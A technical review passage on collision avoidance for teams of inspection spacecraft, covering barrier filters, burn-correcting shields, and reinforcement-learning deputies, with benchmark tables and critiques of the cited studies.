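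The balls have to move with the vehicles, so each vehicle calculates a new ball from its latest position and velocity. If the new ball would overlap another vehicle's current or proposed ball, the vehicle keeps its old one. Otherwise it switches to the new one.

This rule keeps the balls apart in every case. If neither vehicle moves its ball, nothing changes. If one does, it has already checked the new position against the other's current ball. If both do, they have checked the two new balls against each other. The planning program also requires the rest of the stopping path to fit inside the balls that the vehicle would calculate at later steps. The previous stopping path therefore remains available whether or not the ball moves, and Studt and Schildbach use this to prove that the program stays feasible and that no vehicles collide.

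Unlike the pairwise proofs, this one covers a whole team with limited thrust. The extra space it requires would also be modest for inspectors near the chief. With one-second steps, a deputy flying at the speed limit 100 m from the chief would need a ball of about 7 m radius, including its own 5 m radius, so two such deputies would have to stay about 14 m apart instead of 10 m.

The assumptions are harder to satisfy in orbit. The vehicles must follow their model exactly, and each must know the positions and velocities of all the others. The dynamics must also be the same everywhere, so that moving a vehicle's starting point shifts its whole path by the same amount. Under the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, this holds only for shifts along the y axis, because x and z affect the acceleration.

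Stopping also takes more fuel for a deputy than for a drone on the ground. Holding still 100 m farther from Earth than the chief takes about 1.9 m/s of delta-v per orbit, nearly a tenth of the 2023 fuel limit. The theory could use a parking orbit as the final safe state, but a ball containing an orbit around the chief would also contain the chief, so two deputies could not have separate balls of this kind. Separate balls also do not control the direction of the line between two deputies, so the Sun constraint would still need its own solution.

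Studt and Schildbach simulated teams of 5, 10 and 20 vehicles moving in a plane, and no vehicles collided. They also tested a narrow passage, where vehicles sometimes had to keep their old balls for a while, and a case in which three vehicles joined the team and one left. A vehicle may stop short of its goal if others block it permanently, so an inspector could miss part of the chief's surface.

### What the deputies need to communicate

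The methods differ more in the information they need than in the amount of data they send:

| Method | Information about other vehicles | Tested on | Orbital dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, 2023 | position and velocity of every deputy | 5 simulated deputies | yes |
| Shares based on acceleration limits | relative position and velocity, plus known or estimated limits | 4 physical robots | no |
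| Range triggers and ranked slack | relative position and velocity, plus whether a radio link exists | 3 simulated vehicles | no |
| Auction | relative position and velocity, plus bids | up to 20 simulated vehicles | no |
| Layered safety | relative position, speed and goal of neighbours in range | drones and simulated air taxis | no |
| Separate balls | position and velocity of every vehicle, from observation | up to 20 simulated vehicles | no |

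Only the 2023 separate filters were tested with orbital dynamics or a Sun constraint, so there is no direct evidence that any of the other methods would have prevented the separate filters' failures. Proportional shares seem the easiest to add, because they need little extra information and work for any pairwise barrier condition. They would still fail when a deputy's shares for two neighbours require opposite actions.

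The amount of data is small in every case. With a central filter, each deputy sends six numbers for its state and three for its requested thrust, and receives three back. For ten deputies, at one step per second and 64 bits per number, this is about 8 kilobits per second before overhead. Separate filters that only share states need about half as much. An auction could need more than the central filter, because two bids for each of 135 constraints add 270 numbers.

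Lost or outdated messages are a greater concern. In the layered filter, both vehicles must solve the same program, so each needs the other's current state and requested command. If one uses older data, the two solutions may be incompatible. In an auction, a lost bid could lead each deputy to assign the constraint to the other. It would be safer for both to keep enforcing it until they have confirmed which one is responsible. Separate balls need no messages, but an error in a neighbour's estimated position could make a deputy move its ball into occupied space. Letting one deputy burn at a time, as Stephenson and Schaub do, avoids dividing the thrust, but the deputies then need to agree on whose turn it is.

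## Training experiments with several learned deputies

Most of the filter tests described so far used scripted or idle controllers. A learned team chooses its own control requests, which affect how often deputies come close to each other and how much the filter has to intervene. Researchers have trained several such teams in simulation, mostly without a filter. The main exception is a 2024 study in which Dunlap and colleagues trained three deputies with a barrier filter in place. Calculated figures without a named source are this report's own, based on published values.

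### Choosing viewpoints without a filter

The earliest of these teams split control between a learned planner, which chooses the viewpoint a deputy should visit next, and a separate controller, which flies the deputy there. Lei, Shubert and colleagues built such a system for several deputies in 2022. Its deputies shared one policy and had to visit a full set of inspection points that turned with the target, according to *Exposure-Based Multi-Agent Inspection of a Tumbling Target Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aurand, Cutlip and colleagues, 2023).

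Aurand and colleagues changed the goal from visiting points to seeing the target's surface. Their three deputies move between 20 viewpoints on a sphere of 200 m radius, fixed in Hill's frame, while the target rotates inside it. A deputy takes a picture only when it arrives at a viewpoint or chooses to stay there for another turn. The target is a model of NASA's Aura satellite with 9,514 surface points, and there is no lighting condition.

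The planner uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each of the 20 possible moves and the deputy takes the move with the highest estimate. The deputies broadcast their positions and velocities but do not share what they have photographed, so each network has a memory that helps it estimate how much of the target the team has covered.

The reward for each move is twice the fraction of the remaining unseen points that the new picture captures, minus a penalty for delta-v. If 2,000 points are still unseen, a picture that captures 500 of them gives a reward of 0.5 before the penalty. An earlier version divided by all 9,514 points, so the same picture would have given about 0.1. With that version, the deputies saved fuel late in the inspection instead of looking for the remaining points.

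Aurand and colleagues trained a separate policy for each deputy because a shared policy did not explore enough. The deputies took on different roles. When the target spun about one axis 94 times per orbit, one deputy stayed at almost the same viewpoint and photographed the surface as it turned. Another moved to photograph the ends of the target, which the first could not see.

The team ran 100 inspections for each of five kinds of rotation:

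| Target's motion | Mean duration | Mean accumulated delta-v |
|---|---|---|
| Still in Hill's frame | 6,625 s | 2.08 m/s |
| Still relative to the stars | 4,752 s | 2.35 m/s |
| Spinning about one axis | 3,642 s | 1.74 m/s |
| Stable tumble | 5,229 s | 3.20 m/s |
| Chaotic tumble | 3,910 s | 2.55 m/s |

Mean coverage was between 83.0% and 83.6% in every case, but this is of little use for comparing the cases because each run ended once coverage reached 83%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% is a percentage of only the points that a deputy could possibly see, and corresponds to 85% of all points.

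Nothing in this system prevents a collision. Aurand and colleagues left out collision constraints and fuel limits to keep the simulation simple, and the reward has no penalty for coming too close. Neighbouring viewpoints are roughly 150 m apart, so deputies at different viewpoints are safe. But a deputy may choose a viewpoint that another already occupies, and two deputies may cross paths while moving between viewpoints. The reward discourages duplicate pictures, which gives deputies some reason to spread out but does not affect how close they pass in flight. The paper does not report separation distances or whether any deputies collided, so its results are evidence that the deputies can divide the work, but not that they can do it safely.

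In 2024, the same five researchers published a journal article on the subject, *Deep Q-Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Inspection of a Tumbling Target*. In *Stability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Inspection*, Lei, Lippay and colleagues (2025) tested the two-layer approach on a ground testbed.

### One deputy trained with and without a filter

The filtered team builds on an earlier study of a single deputy whose policy controlled both position and orientation (six degrees of freedom). In that study, Dunlap and colleagues trained ten policies with the filter and ten without it, for 5 million steps each, and tested every policy on the same 100 starting situations. Both groups learned to complete the inspection, typically in 3,264 seconds with the filter and 3,031 without it.

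They also reported the average share of time that the deputies spent in violation of each constraint:

| Constraint | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Any constraint | 4.74% | 0.22% |
| Distance-dependent speed limit | 4.24% | 0.001% |
| Sensor too close to the Sun | 0.50% | 0 |
| Separation from the chief | 0.14% | 0 |
| Velocity caps, all three axes together | 0 | 0.21% |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.007% |

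Dunlap and colleagues used ordinary means for these figures so that rare bad runs would still count. The filter removed the violations that could destroy a spacecraft or a sensor. The remaining violations occurred when constraints conflicted and the filter used its slack.

In almost all of those violations, a deputy exceeded the velocity cap, which this study set at 5 m/s per axis. The speed limit allows 5 m/s only beyond about 620 m from the chief, and the deputies started 50 to 100 m away. The violations therefore probably came from a few runs in which the deputy strayed far from the chief.

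The filter also made early training much more productive. Untrained deputies with the filter stayed near the chief and inspected almost all the points from the beginning. Without it, they inspected very few, because they soon crashed, ran out of power or flew out of bounds, which ended the episode.

Training with the filter did less to discourage reckless commands. The learning algorithm recorded the policy's requested command even when the filter replaced it, so a reckless command that the filter corrected led to no crash and no crash penalty. Dunlap and colleagues tested each policy only in the setting in which they had trained it, so their results do not show how the filter-trained policies would fly without the filter.

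### Three deputies with one policy

Dunlap and colleagues trained three deputies together for the multi-deputy study. They completed the paper in December 2024 and presented it in Hawaii in 2025, according to the reference list of *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025).

Each deputy chooses three thrusts and three torques. Its thrusters are fixed to its body, so turning to aim its camera also changes the directions in which it can thrust. The camera's 20-degree field of view covers the whole chief from about 58 m away. At the permitted rotation rate, a deputy facing directly away from the chief needs about a minute and a half to turn to face it.

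Each episode has a random priority direction, and the chief's 100 surface points have more weight the nearer they are to it. The weights add up to 1, and the team succeeds when it has inspected points with a total weight of at least 0.95 within two orbits. The deputies must also finish on paths that would not lead them into the chief if they drifted for another orbit.

At each step, a deputy receives the following rewards:

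| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Inspecting new points | the weight of those points |
| Using fuel | −0.1 per m/s of delta-v |
| Turning | −0.1 times the total torque in newton metres |
| Pointing the camera at the chief | up to +0.0005 |
| Finishing on a path that would hit the chief | −1 |

A deputy earns the first reward only for points that it inspects itself. Three deputies together can earn at most 1 from inspection, or about 0.33 each on average, and the penalty for using 3.3 m/s of delta-v would cancel that 0.33. Keeping the camera on the chief for 3,500 seconds adds up to 0.175, a substantial part of a deputy's reward.

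The reward contains no penalty for approaching another deputy. A collision would end the episode for that deputy, so it would receive no later reward, but the filter is meant to prevent collisions during training.

Unlike Aurand and colleagues, this team trained one policy on the experience of all three deputies and gave each deputy a copy. An operator can add a fourth deputy by making another copy. The team trained every version of the policy with ten random seeds, and each run lasted 10 million steps, or about three years of simulated flight.

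### Constraints on heat, power and pointing

The filter enforces 13 constraints on each deputy and one on each pair. The constraints on position and velocity resemble those of the 2023 list, with looser speed limits. The control of orientation brings new ones:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Angle between the sensor and the Sun | at least 20° |
| Temperature of one side panel | at most 10°C |
| Battery charge | at least 1 kJ |
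| Rotation | at most 2° per second about each axis |

The panel can reach its temperature limit within a single inspection. If it faces the Sun directly, it warms from its starting temperature of 3–7°C to the limit in 19 to 45 minutes. It cools at less than a seventh of that rate when it faces dark space, so a deputy cannot quickly cool a panel that has become hot.

Battery charge is more urgent. A deputy starts with 5–7 kJ and uses 15 W, so without sunlight on its solar panels it reaches the limit in four to seven minutes. The panels supply up to 45 W and must point within about 71° of the Sun to supply the 15 W it uses.

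These panels are on the opposite side from the camera. A deputy with a steady charge therefore points its camera at least 109° away from the Sun, much farther than the sensor constraint requires. This is also a good direction for photographing the chief's sunlit side, so the battery constraint helps with the inspection. The single-deputy paper puts the panels on the same side as the camera. This is probably a mistake, because a deputy photographing the sunlit side would then get no power.

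Most of these constraints need an extended form of the barrier condition. Thrust changes a deputy's speed directly, but torque changes where the camera points only by first changing the rate of turn. Let h be the angle left before the sensor reaches its limit. The filter first combines this angle with its rate of change,

$$\psi_1=\dot h+\alpha_1(h)$$

and then applies a barrier condition to the result:

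$$\dot\psi_1+\alpha_2(\psi_1)\ge 0$$

Suppose 10° remain, the sensor is turning towards the Sun at 1° per second, and α₁(h) = 0.1h, again chosen for illustration. Then ψ₁ is zero, and the condition requires the deputy to slow its turn by at least 0.1° per second every second, which is a tenth of what its reaction wheels can do.

Torque takes one more step to affect temperature or battery charge. Dunlap and colleagues shorten this path by adding a small term to the constraints for the angle between the panel and the Sun. This tightens the temperature limit by less than 0.1°C. The term also helps the battery constraint when the solar panels face away from the Sun. A small turn then doesn't change the power they supply, so the original constraint would not indicate which way to turn.

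The policy acts every ten seconds, which makes training easier because a full-length episode needs about 1,200 decisions instead of 12,000. But at the maximum rotation rate, the sensor can turn 20° between decisions, twice the 10° safety buffer in its Sun constraint. The filter checks every second, so the sensor can turn at most 2° between checks.

Only the two collision constraints have no slack, so the filter may relax passive safety, the Sun constraint or the battery limit if it finds no other solution. All the constraints with slack have the same slack weight, although some are expressed in units of speed and others in units of angle, temperature or energy. Which one the filter relaxes therefore depends partly on the units. In the single-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights so that the filter relaxes less important constraints first.

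### How a deputy observes the others

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs. If each deputy's network took the other deputies' positions as inputs, it would need three inputs for each of them, so each team size would need its own network.

Dunlap and colleagues instead divide the space around a deputy into a fixed set of directions and give the policy one number for each. This resembles lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected light, but the simulation does not model the light. They tested four versions, using either 8 or 100 directions and giving the policy either the distance to the nearest deputy or the number of deputies in each direction.

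The policy also receives 22 other numbers describing the deputy's own state, the Sun, the priority direction and the nearest cluster of uninspected points. This brings its input to 30 or 122 numbers regardless of team size, so the same network works for any team. A list would sometimes be shorter, needing only 12 numbers for the four neighbours in a team of five. The problem the filter solves still grows with the team.

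With 100 directions, each covers a cone that extends about 11° from its centre, so the policy can locate a neighbour 100 m away to within about 20 m sideways. With eight directions, the position is much less certain. None of the versions includes the neighbours' velocities.

The distance versions also make a neighbour harder to distinguish from empty space as it gets closer, which is a weakness for collision avoidance. The number is zero for an empty direction and the distance divided by 800 m for an occupied one, so a neighbour 200 m away gives 0.25, but one 10 m away gives only 0.0125. Using one minus the scaled distance would avoid this.

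### Results for one to five deputies

For comparison, Dunlap and colleagues trained two more versions that receive nothing about other deputies. One trained in a team of three and the other trained alone. When they tested all six versions with three deputies, every version had a success rate of 100%, but the rewards differed:

| Information about other deputies | Reward with three deputies |
|---|---|
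| Nearest distance in 100 directions | highest |
| Nearest distance in 8 directions | second |
| Number of deputies in 100 directions | third |
| None, trained in a team | below these three |
| None, trained alone | similar to the previous row |
| Number of deputies in 8 directions | lowest |

Distance was more useful than a count, and a count in only eight directions was worse than no information. The best policy, which used 100 distances, took longer to train and overtook the versions with fewer inputs only later.

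The success rates given at the start come from testing these policies without retraining. With one deputy, the best rate was about 90%, achieved by the policy that had trained alone. With two, the policy with eight distances and the team-trained policy without information fell short of 100%. With three or more, the success rate was 100%.

The policy with 100 distances also used a similar amount of fuel, measured as the team's total delta-v, for all team sizes, so each deputy used less as the team grew. The policy with eight distances behaved similarly with three or more deputies, while the other versions used more in total. In one example with three deputies, each used less than 2 m/s and the team finished in just under 3,500 seconds.

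This is well below the 15.9 m/s typical of a single deputy trained with the filter in the earlier study. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from teamwork, because the fuel penalty is five times as high in the multi-deputy study and each deputy has only part of the chief to inspect.

The 100% success rates are interquartile means, so they ignore the lowest quarter of the results. The paper does not say whether a result is one episode or the success rate of one trained policy. If it is one episode, the figure could be 100% even if a quarter of the episodes failed, and the figure of about 90% for one deputy would correspond to a success rate of about 70% over all episodes.

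### Did the deputies learn to avoid each other?

Three to five copies of the policy that trained alone flew together with a success rate of 100%, although that policy never encountered another deputy during training and receives no information about others. A deputy that collides does not succeed, so these copies avoided collisions without having learned to. A high success rate in these experiments is therefore not enough to show that a policy learned to avoid collisions.

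The runtime assurance filter receives the exact position and velocity of every deputy, whatever the policy observes. In a real mission, deputies would need a radio link or sensors to supply this information, even if their policies did not communicate and had restricted observations.

Success rates were also close to 100% throughout training, even in the early stages. The policies are unlikely to have learned to avoid collisions by then, and Dunlap and colleagues attribute the early success to the filter, which prevents crashes and keeps the deputies within range.

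A rough estimate suggests that deputies in larger teams came close enough to need the filter fairly often. If the deputies move independently at 50 to 100 m from the chief, with a relative speed of 0.3 m/s, any given pair has about a 9% chance of coming within 10 m of each other over 3,500 seconds. At least one pair would then do so in about a quarter of inspections with three deputies and six in ten with five. The speed is a guess, and the deputies do not move independently, because they all follow the same sunlight using the same policy, which may bring them closer together.

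Some apparent cooperation may also come from information about the chief. Each point counts only once for the whole team, so the direction of the nearest uninspected cluster appears to reflect what every deputy has photographed. A deputy could then avoid duplicating work without having the others' positions. By contrast, the deputies of Aurand and colleagues have each other's positions but no information about what the others have photographed.

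The policies that observe distances may still have learned something about spacing. They earned more reward and used less fuel, perhaps because the deputies spread out and divided the surface between them, or because they triggered the filter less often and wasted less fuel on its corrections. But they could earn this reward without learning to stay clear of an approaching neighbour, and their inputs would make such avoidance difficult to learn.

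Dunlap and colleagues do not report violations, slack use, or how often the filter intervened. For the team, the most useful additions would be the number of interventions caused by the separation constraint and a test of the same policies with the filter off. If the policies with 100 distances then collided less often than those without information, that would be direct evidence that they had learned to avoid collisions. Until such a test is done, the results show that a learned team can complete inspections with this filter on, but collision avoidance should be attributed mainly to the filter.

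### A 2026 team without a filter

More recently, Quinn, Gopu and colleagues (2026) trained three deputies without a filter in *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection*. They wanted to reward pictures that are useful for building a three-dimensional model, instead of counting points on a sphere. The value of a picture depends on its distance from the target, its lighting and how much its angle differs from those of earlier pictures. A picture too similar to an existing one can reduce the total.

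Each deputy has two learned layers. The upper layer chooses where to go, when to take a picture and when to stop, and the lower layer controls the thrust. Half of a deputy's picture reward comes from its own pictures and half from the whole team's. Quinn and colleagues found this mixture essential to keep some deputies from leaving the work to others.

Safety depends on a penalty in the lower layer's reward. Each ten-second step that a deputy spends within 25 m of the target or another deputy subtracts 5,000, about the reward for 50 perfect pictures. This is a far stronger deterrent than the single-deputy penalty described at the start, where a crash subtracted as much as ten new points added. But Quinn and colleagues do not report how often their deputies came within 25 m, so there is no evidence of how well the penalty worked.

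The training experiments support the idea that a filter helps deputies learn. Without one, many policies left the permitted region to end the episode early, or did nothing. The team had to begin with almost no fuel penalty and a reward for staying in the region, then raise the penalty slowly, because the deputies stopped using their thrusters if it rose too quickly.

They also tried replacing the list of picture positions with a count of pictures in each direction around the target, similar to the direction-based observations of Dunlap and colleagues, but could not train a good policy with it. Each deputy still receives the full state of every teammate, so the networks only work for a team of three.

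Software could reconstruct much of the target from the pictures the best policies produced. One program produced a clean model but left out many photographed sections, and another produced a more complete but fuzzier one.

Carer and Abdin see limitations in both ways of handling safety. A penalty in the reward usually fixes one balance between safety and performance, while a filter does not let the designer set a tolerated probability of violation. Quinn and colleagues suggest replacing their learned lower layer with a conventional controller that also avoids collisions. They consider safety assurance crucial for using learned policies this close to other spacecraft, and leave it to future work.

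## Benchmarks of trained policies with the shield on and off

Dunlap and colleagues did not report any runs of their learned team with the filter off. In 2025, Stephenson and Schaub compared trained policies with and without a shield for short burns, for one deputy and for two. Figures without a named source were calculated from published values.

### Burning, drifting and deciding again

At each decision, a deputy's policy outputs four numbers. Three set a velocity change of up to 1 m/s in any direction, and the fourth sets how long the deputy drifts before its next decision. Because drifts differ in length, the training method discounts rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. The policies learned to make many small burns with fairly short drifts between them, and so did extra versions that Stephenson and Schaub trained with a fixed penalty for each burn.

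The chief is a sphere of 1 m radius with 100 surface points, and the same side always faces Earth. Its orbit lies between 500 and 1,100 km and may be slightly elliptical. A point counts as inspected if a deputy photographs it from within 250 m at a suitable angle while the Sun is within 60° of directly overhead and Earth does not block the light. On many orbits, some points never meet the light condition, so the task is complete when the team has inspected 90% of the points that can meet it.

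Each deputy starts 250 to 750 m from the chief, moving at up to 1 m/s in a random direction. It has 10 m/s of delta-v, and the team has ten orbits, or about 17 hours, to inspect the chief. Unlike the continuous-thrust policies, this policy receives the deputy's remaining delta-v as an input.

### The smallest safe change to a burn

Before a deputy burns, the shield predicts where the burn would take it. Let Δv be the burn that the policy requests and δv the shield's change to it. The shield solves

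$$\min_{\delta v}\ \|\delta v\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Delta v+\delta v\|\le 1\text{ m/s}$$

and, for every other spacecraft c,

$$\|r_c(t)\|>R_c\quad\text{for}\quad t_0\le t\le t_0+t_{max}$$

Here $r_c(t)$ is the deputy's predicted position relative to spacecraft c if the deputy drifts after the burn, and $R_c$ is the radius of the keep-out region. The general version allows an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. In the benchmark with one deputy, the radius is 10 m and the prediction covers four orbits, compared with 500 seconds in the barrier filters.

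Only the deputy about to burn has to avoid the others, so the shield sets just three numbers for any team size. But each extra spacecraft adds another path to check.

A deputy can often avoid a sphere by passing on either side of it. The solver may therefore choose the side that requires a larger change to the burn, but the resulting burn is still safe.

The shield guards against fewer dangers than the barrier filters. It does not keep the Sun out of the camera's view, limit total fuel use or stop a deputy from drifting out of range. Leaving the 1 km region ends an episode, but only the reward discourages it.

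### Safety for unlimited time

Four orbits without a collision do not guarantee a safe fifth. Earlier in 2025, Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, in *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees*, derived a condition for all later time. Their version covers one deputy and a chief in a circular orbit. Without thrust, the deputy's motion in the orbital plane is

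$$x(t)=A\cos(nt+\phi)+x_{off}$$

$$y(t)=-2A\sin(nt+\phi)-\tfrac{3}{2}n\,x_{off}\,t+y_{off}$$

The deputy flies around a loop of fixed size, and the loop slides along the y axis at a speed proportional to $x_{off}$, the loop's average height above the chief. If $x_{off}$ is zero, the loop stays in place and the deputy repeats the same path, as on a parking orbit, so a check over one full orbit covers all later orbits. If $x_{off}$ is not zero, the deputy will eventually leave, but the danger is that the loop slides across the chief first.

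For elliptical orbits, Stephenson and Schaub express both cases in two inequalities:

$$\delta a\,(y_{min}-R)\le 0$$

$$\delta a\,(y_{max}+R)\le 0$$

The difference in size between the two orbits is δa, which equals $x_{off}$ when the chief's orbit is circular. The bounds $y_{min}$ and $y_{max}$ are the rearmost and foremost positions that the loop can reach at the end of the four-orbit check. A deputy on a larger orbit has a positive δa and falls behind. The lower inequality then requires even the foremost part of its loop to be behind the keep-out region. For a deputy on a smaller orbit, the upper inequality requires even the rearmost part of the loop to be in front of the region. If δa is zero, both inequalities hold.

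Suppose a deputy's loop in the orbital plane is centred on the chief and extends 50 m in x and 100 m in y, with a 10 m keep-out radius. If δa is 1 m, the loop falls back by 9.4 m per orbit. The deputy stays clear for four orbits but enters the keep-out region during the tenth. The path fails the condition because the front of the loop is still 62 m ahead of the chief after four orbits. To pass, the loop must fall back by 110 m in that time, so δa must be at least 2.9 m, and the deputy must also miss the chief on the way.

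The condition is stricter than necessary because it leaves out motion in x and z, which may keep two spacecraft apart while one passes the other. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge this for their circular version.

An engineer implementing that version should use the inequality in the main text. The last two inequalities in the appendix reverse the sign of $x_{off}$, so a deputy far ahead of the chief and drifting back towards it would satisfy them.

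### Choosing the times to check

The shield must keep the deputy out of the keep-out region throughout the four orbits, but a solver can only enforce this at a finite number of moments. If there are too few, the deputy could enter and leave the region between two checks. Checking at a fixed short interval would avoid this but add many unnecessary constraints, since a deputy hundreds of metres away cannot reach the region within seconds.

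Stephenson and Schaub therefore adapt the interval to the distance and speed. If a deputy is a distance D outside the keep-out region and never moves faster than v, it needs at least (D + ε)/v seconds to get a depth ε inside. The interval to the next check may be no longer than that:

$$t_{i+1}-t_i\le\frac{D(t_i)+\varepsilon}{v}$$

With a speed of 0.3 m/s and ε set to 1 m for illustration, the limit is 70 seconds at a distance of 20 m and 10 seconds at 2 m. At 200 m the formula gives 670 seconds, but the method caps the interval at 500 seconds.

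The path depends on the burn, so the shield cannot fix the times in advance. It works in rounds:

1. It solves the problem with one check every 500 seconds.
2. It tests whether any interval on the resulting path is too long.
3. If so, it adds checks where the path needs them and solves the problem again.
4. It stops when every interval is short enough.

The shield keeps the earlier checks in each new round because it could otherwise alternate between two types of solution, each of which looks safe only at its own set of check times. It also keeps a separate set of times for each of the other spacecraft, so a close one doesn't require dense checks against a distant one.

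Four orbits take about 24,000 seconds. Checking every 10 seconds would require 2,400 constraints for each of the other spacecraft, while the 500-second interval starts with about 48.

The shield still approximates v as the higher of the speeds at the two ends of an interval, although the deputy could move slightly faster in between. The error should be small, because relative speed changes over a large part of an orbit and 500 seconds is about a twelfth of an orbit.

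### Why a deputy can always cancel its burn

The safety argument is an induction over burns, starting from the assumption that every deputy is on a path that would stay clear of all other spacecraft if nobody thrust again. The shield allows a deputy to burn only if the burn puts it on another such path. The other deputies are still drifting, so their paths relative to each other do not change. The whole team is therefore on safe paths again when the next deputy selects an action.

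An acceptable burn always exists, because the shield can cancel the requested burn by choosing δv = −Δv. Cancelling uses no fuel, so a deputy that runs out of fuel is already on a safe path, whereas the switching filter for continuous thrust has to reserve fuel to reach one.

This argument is stronger than the one for barrier filters with several deputies, because it rules out a conflict between constraints for any team size. It holds only if drifting indefinitely is acceptable. If the shield also had to keep a deputy within 1 km, for example, cancelling a burn might not satisfy every constraint.

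### Where the argument can fail

The benchmarks do not guarantee the induction's starting assumption that each deputy's initial drift is safe. They give each deputy a random position and velocity without checking where it would drift. A deputy might, for example, start at rest on the z axis and drift into the chief. Cancelling the burn at the first decision may therefore be unsafe, in which case the shield has to find a repair. A repair will usually exist, because the deputy can change its velocity by up to 1 m/s at a distance of at least 250 m, but the induction does not prove this. A mission could avoid the problem by checking the initial paths before handing control to the policies.

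Simultaneous burns would also invalidate the argument. Each deputy would check its new path against the path the other was about to leave, and the two new paths might cross. Stephenson and Schaub reason that deputies with different drift times will need new burns at different moments. This is likely but not certain, and all of them may need a burn at once when an inspection starts. Suppose two deputies each burn every 1,000 seconds and need one second to calculate a burn and share the result. Any given burn then has about a 0.2% chance of overlapping with one by the other deputy, and an inspection of 11,000 seconds has about a 2% chance of at least one overlap. Few overlaps would cause a collision. A rule that lets only one deputy burn at a time would prevent overlaps, but it would need a reliable radio link.

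Thrust and navigation errors are harder to remove, and Stephenson and Schaub do not describe any in their simulation. Over the four-orbit prediction, an error of 1 mm/s along the orbit causes a drift of 73 m, seven times the keep-out radius. A 1% error in a full 1 m/s burn could cause ten times that drift. The next decision can correct such an error if the thrusters still work, but if they have failed, the deputy may be on a path that the shield would have rejected.

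Paths that depend on δa being exactly zero are the most sensitive. In the example above, an error of 1 mm/s would make the centred loop reach the keep-out region after about five orbits. A larger keep-out radius would help for a limited time, but the error keeps growing and would eventually exceed any fixed margin.

Drag and Earth's oblateness, which the shield's predictions leave out, cause the same problem. Suppose drag slows a deputy by 10⁻⁷ m/s² more than the chief, a value chosen only for illustration. At an altitude of 500 km, this moves the deputy 77 m along the orbit in four orbits. Drag also lowers the deputy's orbit, so a deputy that was falling behind because its orbit was 2.9 m larger than the chief's would lose that difference in about three orbits and could then start to catch up again. The unlimited-time guarantee therefore applies to the shield's model, but not necessarily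 to a real spacecraft months after it is abandoned.

A slow solver causes less trouble, because the deputy skips the burn and tries again later if the shield has not found a solution in time. In the benchmark with one deputy, only 0.056% of the calculations took more than 1.5 seconds. Waiting is safe only if the current path is safe, so this fallback depends on the other assumptions.

### The six benchmarks

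Stephenson and Schaub trained seven single-deputy policies with different fuel penalties and chose one that balanced fuel against time. They later trained policies for two deputies together and tested the one with the same fuel penalty. Each row below covers 1,000 simulated cases, and delta-v is the total for the team. In every row, fuel ran out in no more than 0.3% of cases.

| Team | Shield | Success | Collisions | Out of time | Mean duration | Mean delta-v |
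|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deputy | off | 98.7% | 1.0% | 0 | 2.18 orbits | 2.63 m/s |
| One deputy | on | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 2.42 orbits | 2.93 m/s |
| Two deputies, policy trained alone | off | 84.9% | 15.0% | 0 | 1.74 orbits | 4.70 m/s |
| Two deputies, policy trained alone | on | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 1.83 orbits | 5.19 m/s |
| Two deputies, trained together | off | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0 | 2.37 orbits | 3.61 m/s |
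| Two deputies, trained together | on | 93.3% | 0 | 6.8% | 2.97 orbits | 4.18 m/s |

No shielded case ended in a collision, so the true collision rate for each shielded row is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming the same distribution of starting states and a simulation without navigation error.

### One deputy

The single deputy was trained with a penalty for collisions, but it still hit the chief in about 1% of cases without the shield. With the shield, the inspection took on average 0.24 orbits (roughly 24 minutes) longer and used 0.30 m/s more delta-v.

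The shield changed more than a third of the burns, by an average of 0.052 m/s. Since only 1% of the unshielded cases ended in a collision, most of these changes cannot have prevented an immediate crash. They probably moved the deputy from a path that was safe for the moment to one that met the unlimited-time condition.

The shield took 0.079 seconds per burn on average. The version for circular orbits, which checks the path at a fixed short interval, took about 1.0 second. The adaptive method seems to save more computing time than it adds, though the two papers may have used different computers.

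The text and the figures of the two-deputy paper disagree in several places:

| Result | Text | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions of one deputy without the shield | three | 1.0%, or ten |
| Burns that the shield changed | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Shielded cases of one deputy that failed | 2% | 0.3% |
| Extra delta-v for two deputies with the policy trained alone | 0.51 m/s | 0.49 m/s |

The figures are probably the better source for the single deputy, because the increases in fuel and duration given in the text match them. Only the number of collisions affects the conclusion. If the shield had no effect, the chance that ten collisions would all fall in the unshielded set would be about one in a thousand. With three collisions, the chance would be one in eight, so the evidence of an effect would be weak. The simulation environment is open source, and AVS Lab's *RSO Inspection* gives a worked example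 of configuring it, so another group could repeat the benchmark and settle the question.

The earlier single-deputy paper also reports 1,000 cases with and without the shield:

| Result | Shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Collisions | 2 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Mean delta-v | 2.8 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Mean duration | 3.2 orbits | 2.9 orbits |

Here the shield changed only 5.6% of the burns, and the inspection used slightly less fuel and took slightly less time, which surprised Stephenson and colleagues. Two collisions are too few to show that the shield works. The result mainly shows that the shield need not slow an inspection.

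The task was also easier for the shield because the deputy started almost at rest relative to the chief and the chief's orbit was circular. The later study changed both conditions and used a new policy, so it is unclear which change raised the intervention rate to 36%.

Both papers include a run in which the shield enforced a keep-out radius of 100 m, far larger than the collision distance in training. The deputy completed the inspection and never came closer than 100 m. An operator could therefore widen the margin around a damaged satellite without retraining the policy. However, each paper reports only one such run, and a radius near the 250 m camera range would leave little room for inspection.

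### Two copies of a policy trained alone

The most collisions occurred when two deputies each ran a copy of the single-deputy policy. Each copy received the list of regions the team had already inspected, but not the other deputy's position or velocity.

The 15% collision rate came from the similarity of the copies. Both policies steered their deputies to the same well-lit position near the chief and then along almost the same path. The earlier estimate that two inspectors have about a 9% chance of a close encounter assumed independent movement, whereas these deputies headed for the same place at the same time.

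The clearest evidence that the shield works is that the team had about 150 collisions without it and none with it, a difference that cannot be due to chance. With the shield on, the team used about 0.5 m/s more delta-v and took 0.09 orbits longer. These differences could be slightly off if the averages for the unshielded team include runs that a collision cut short.

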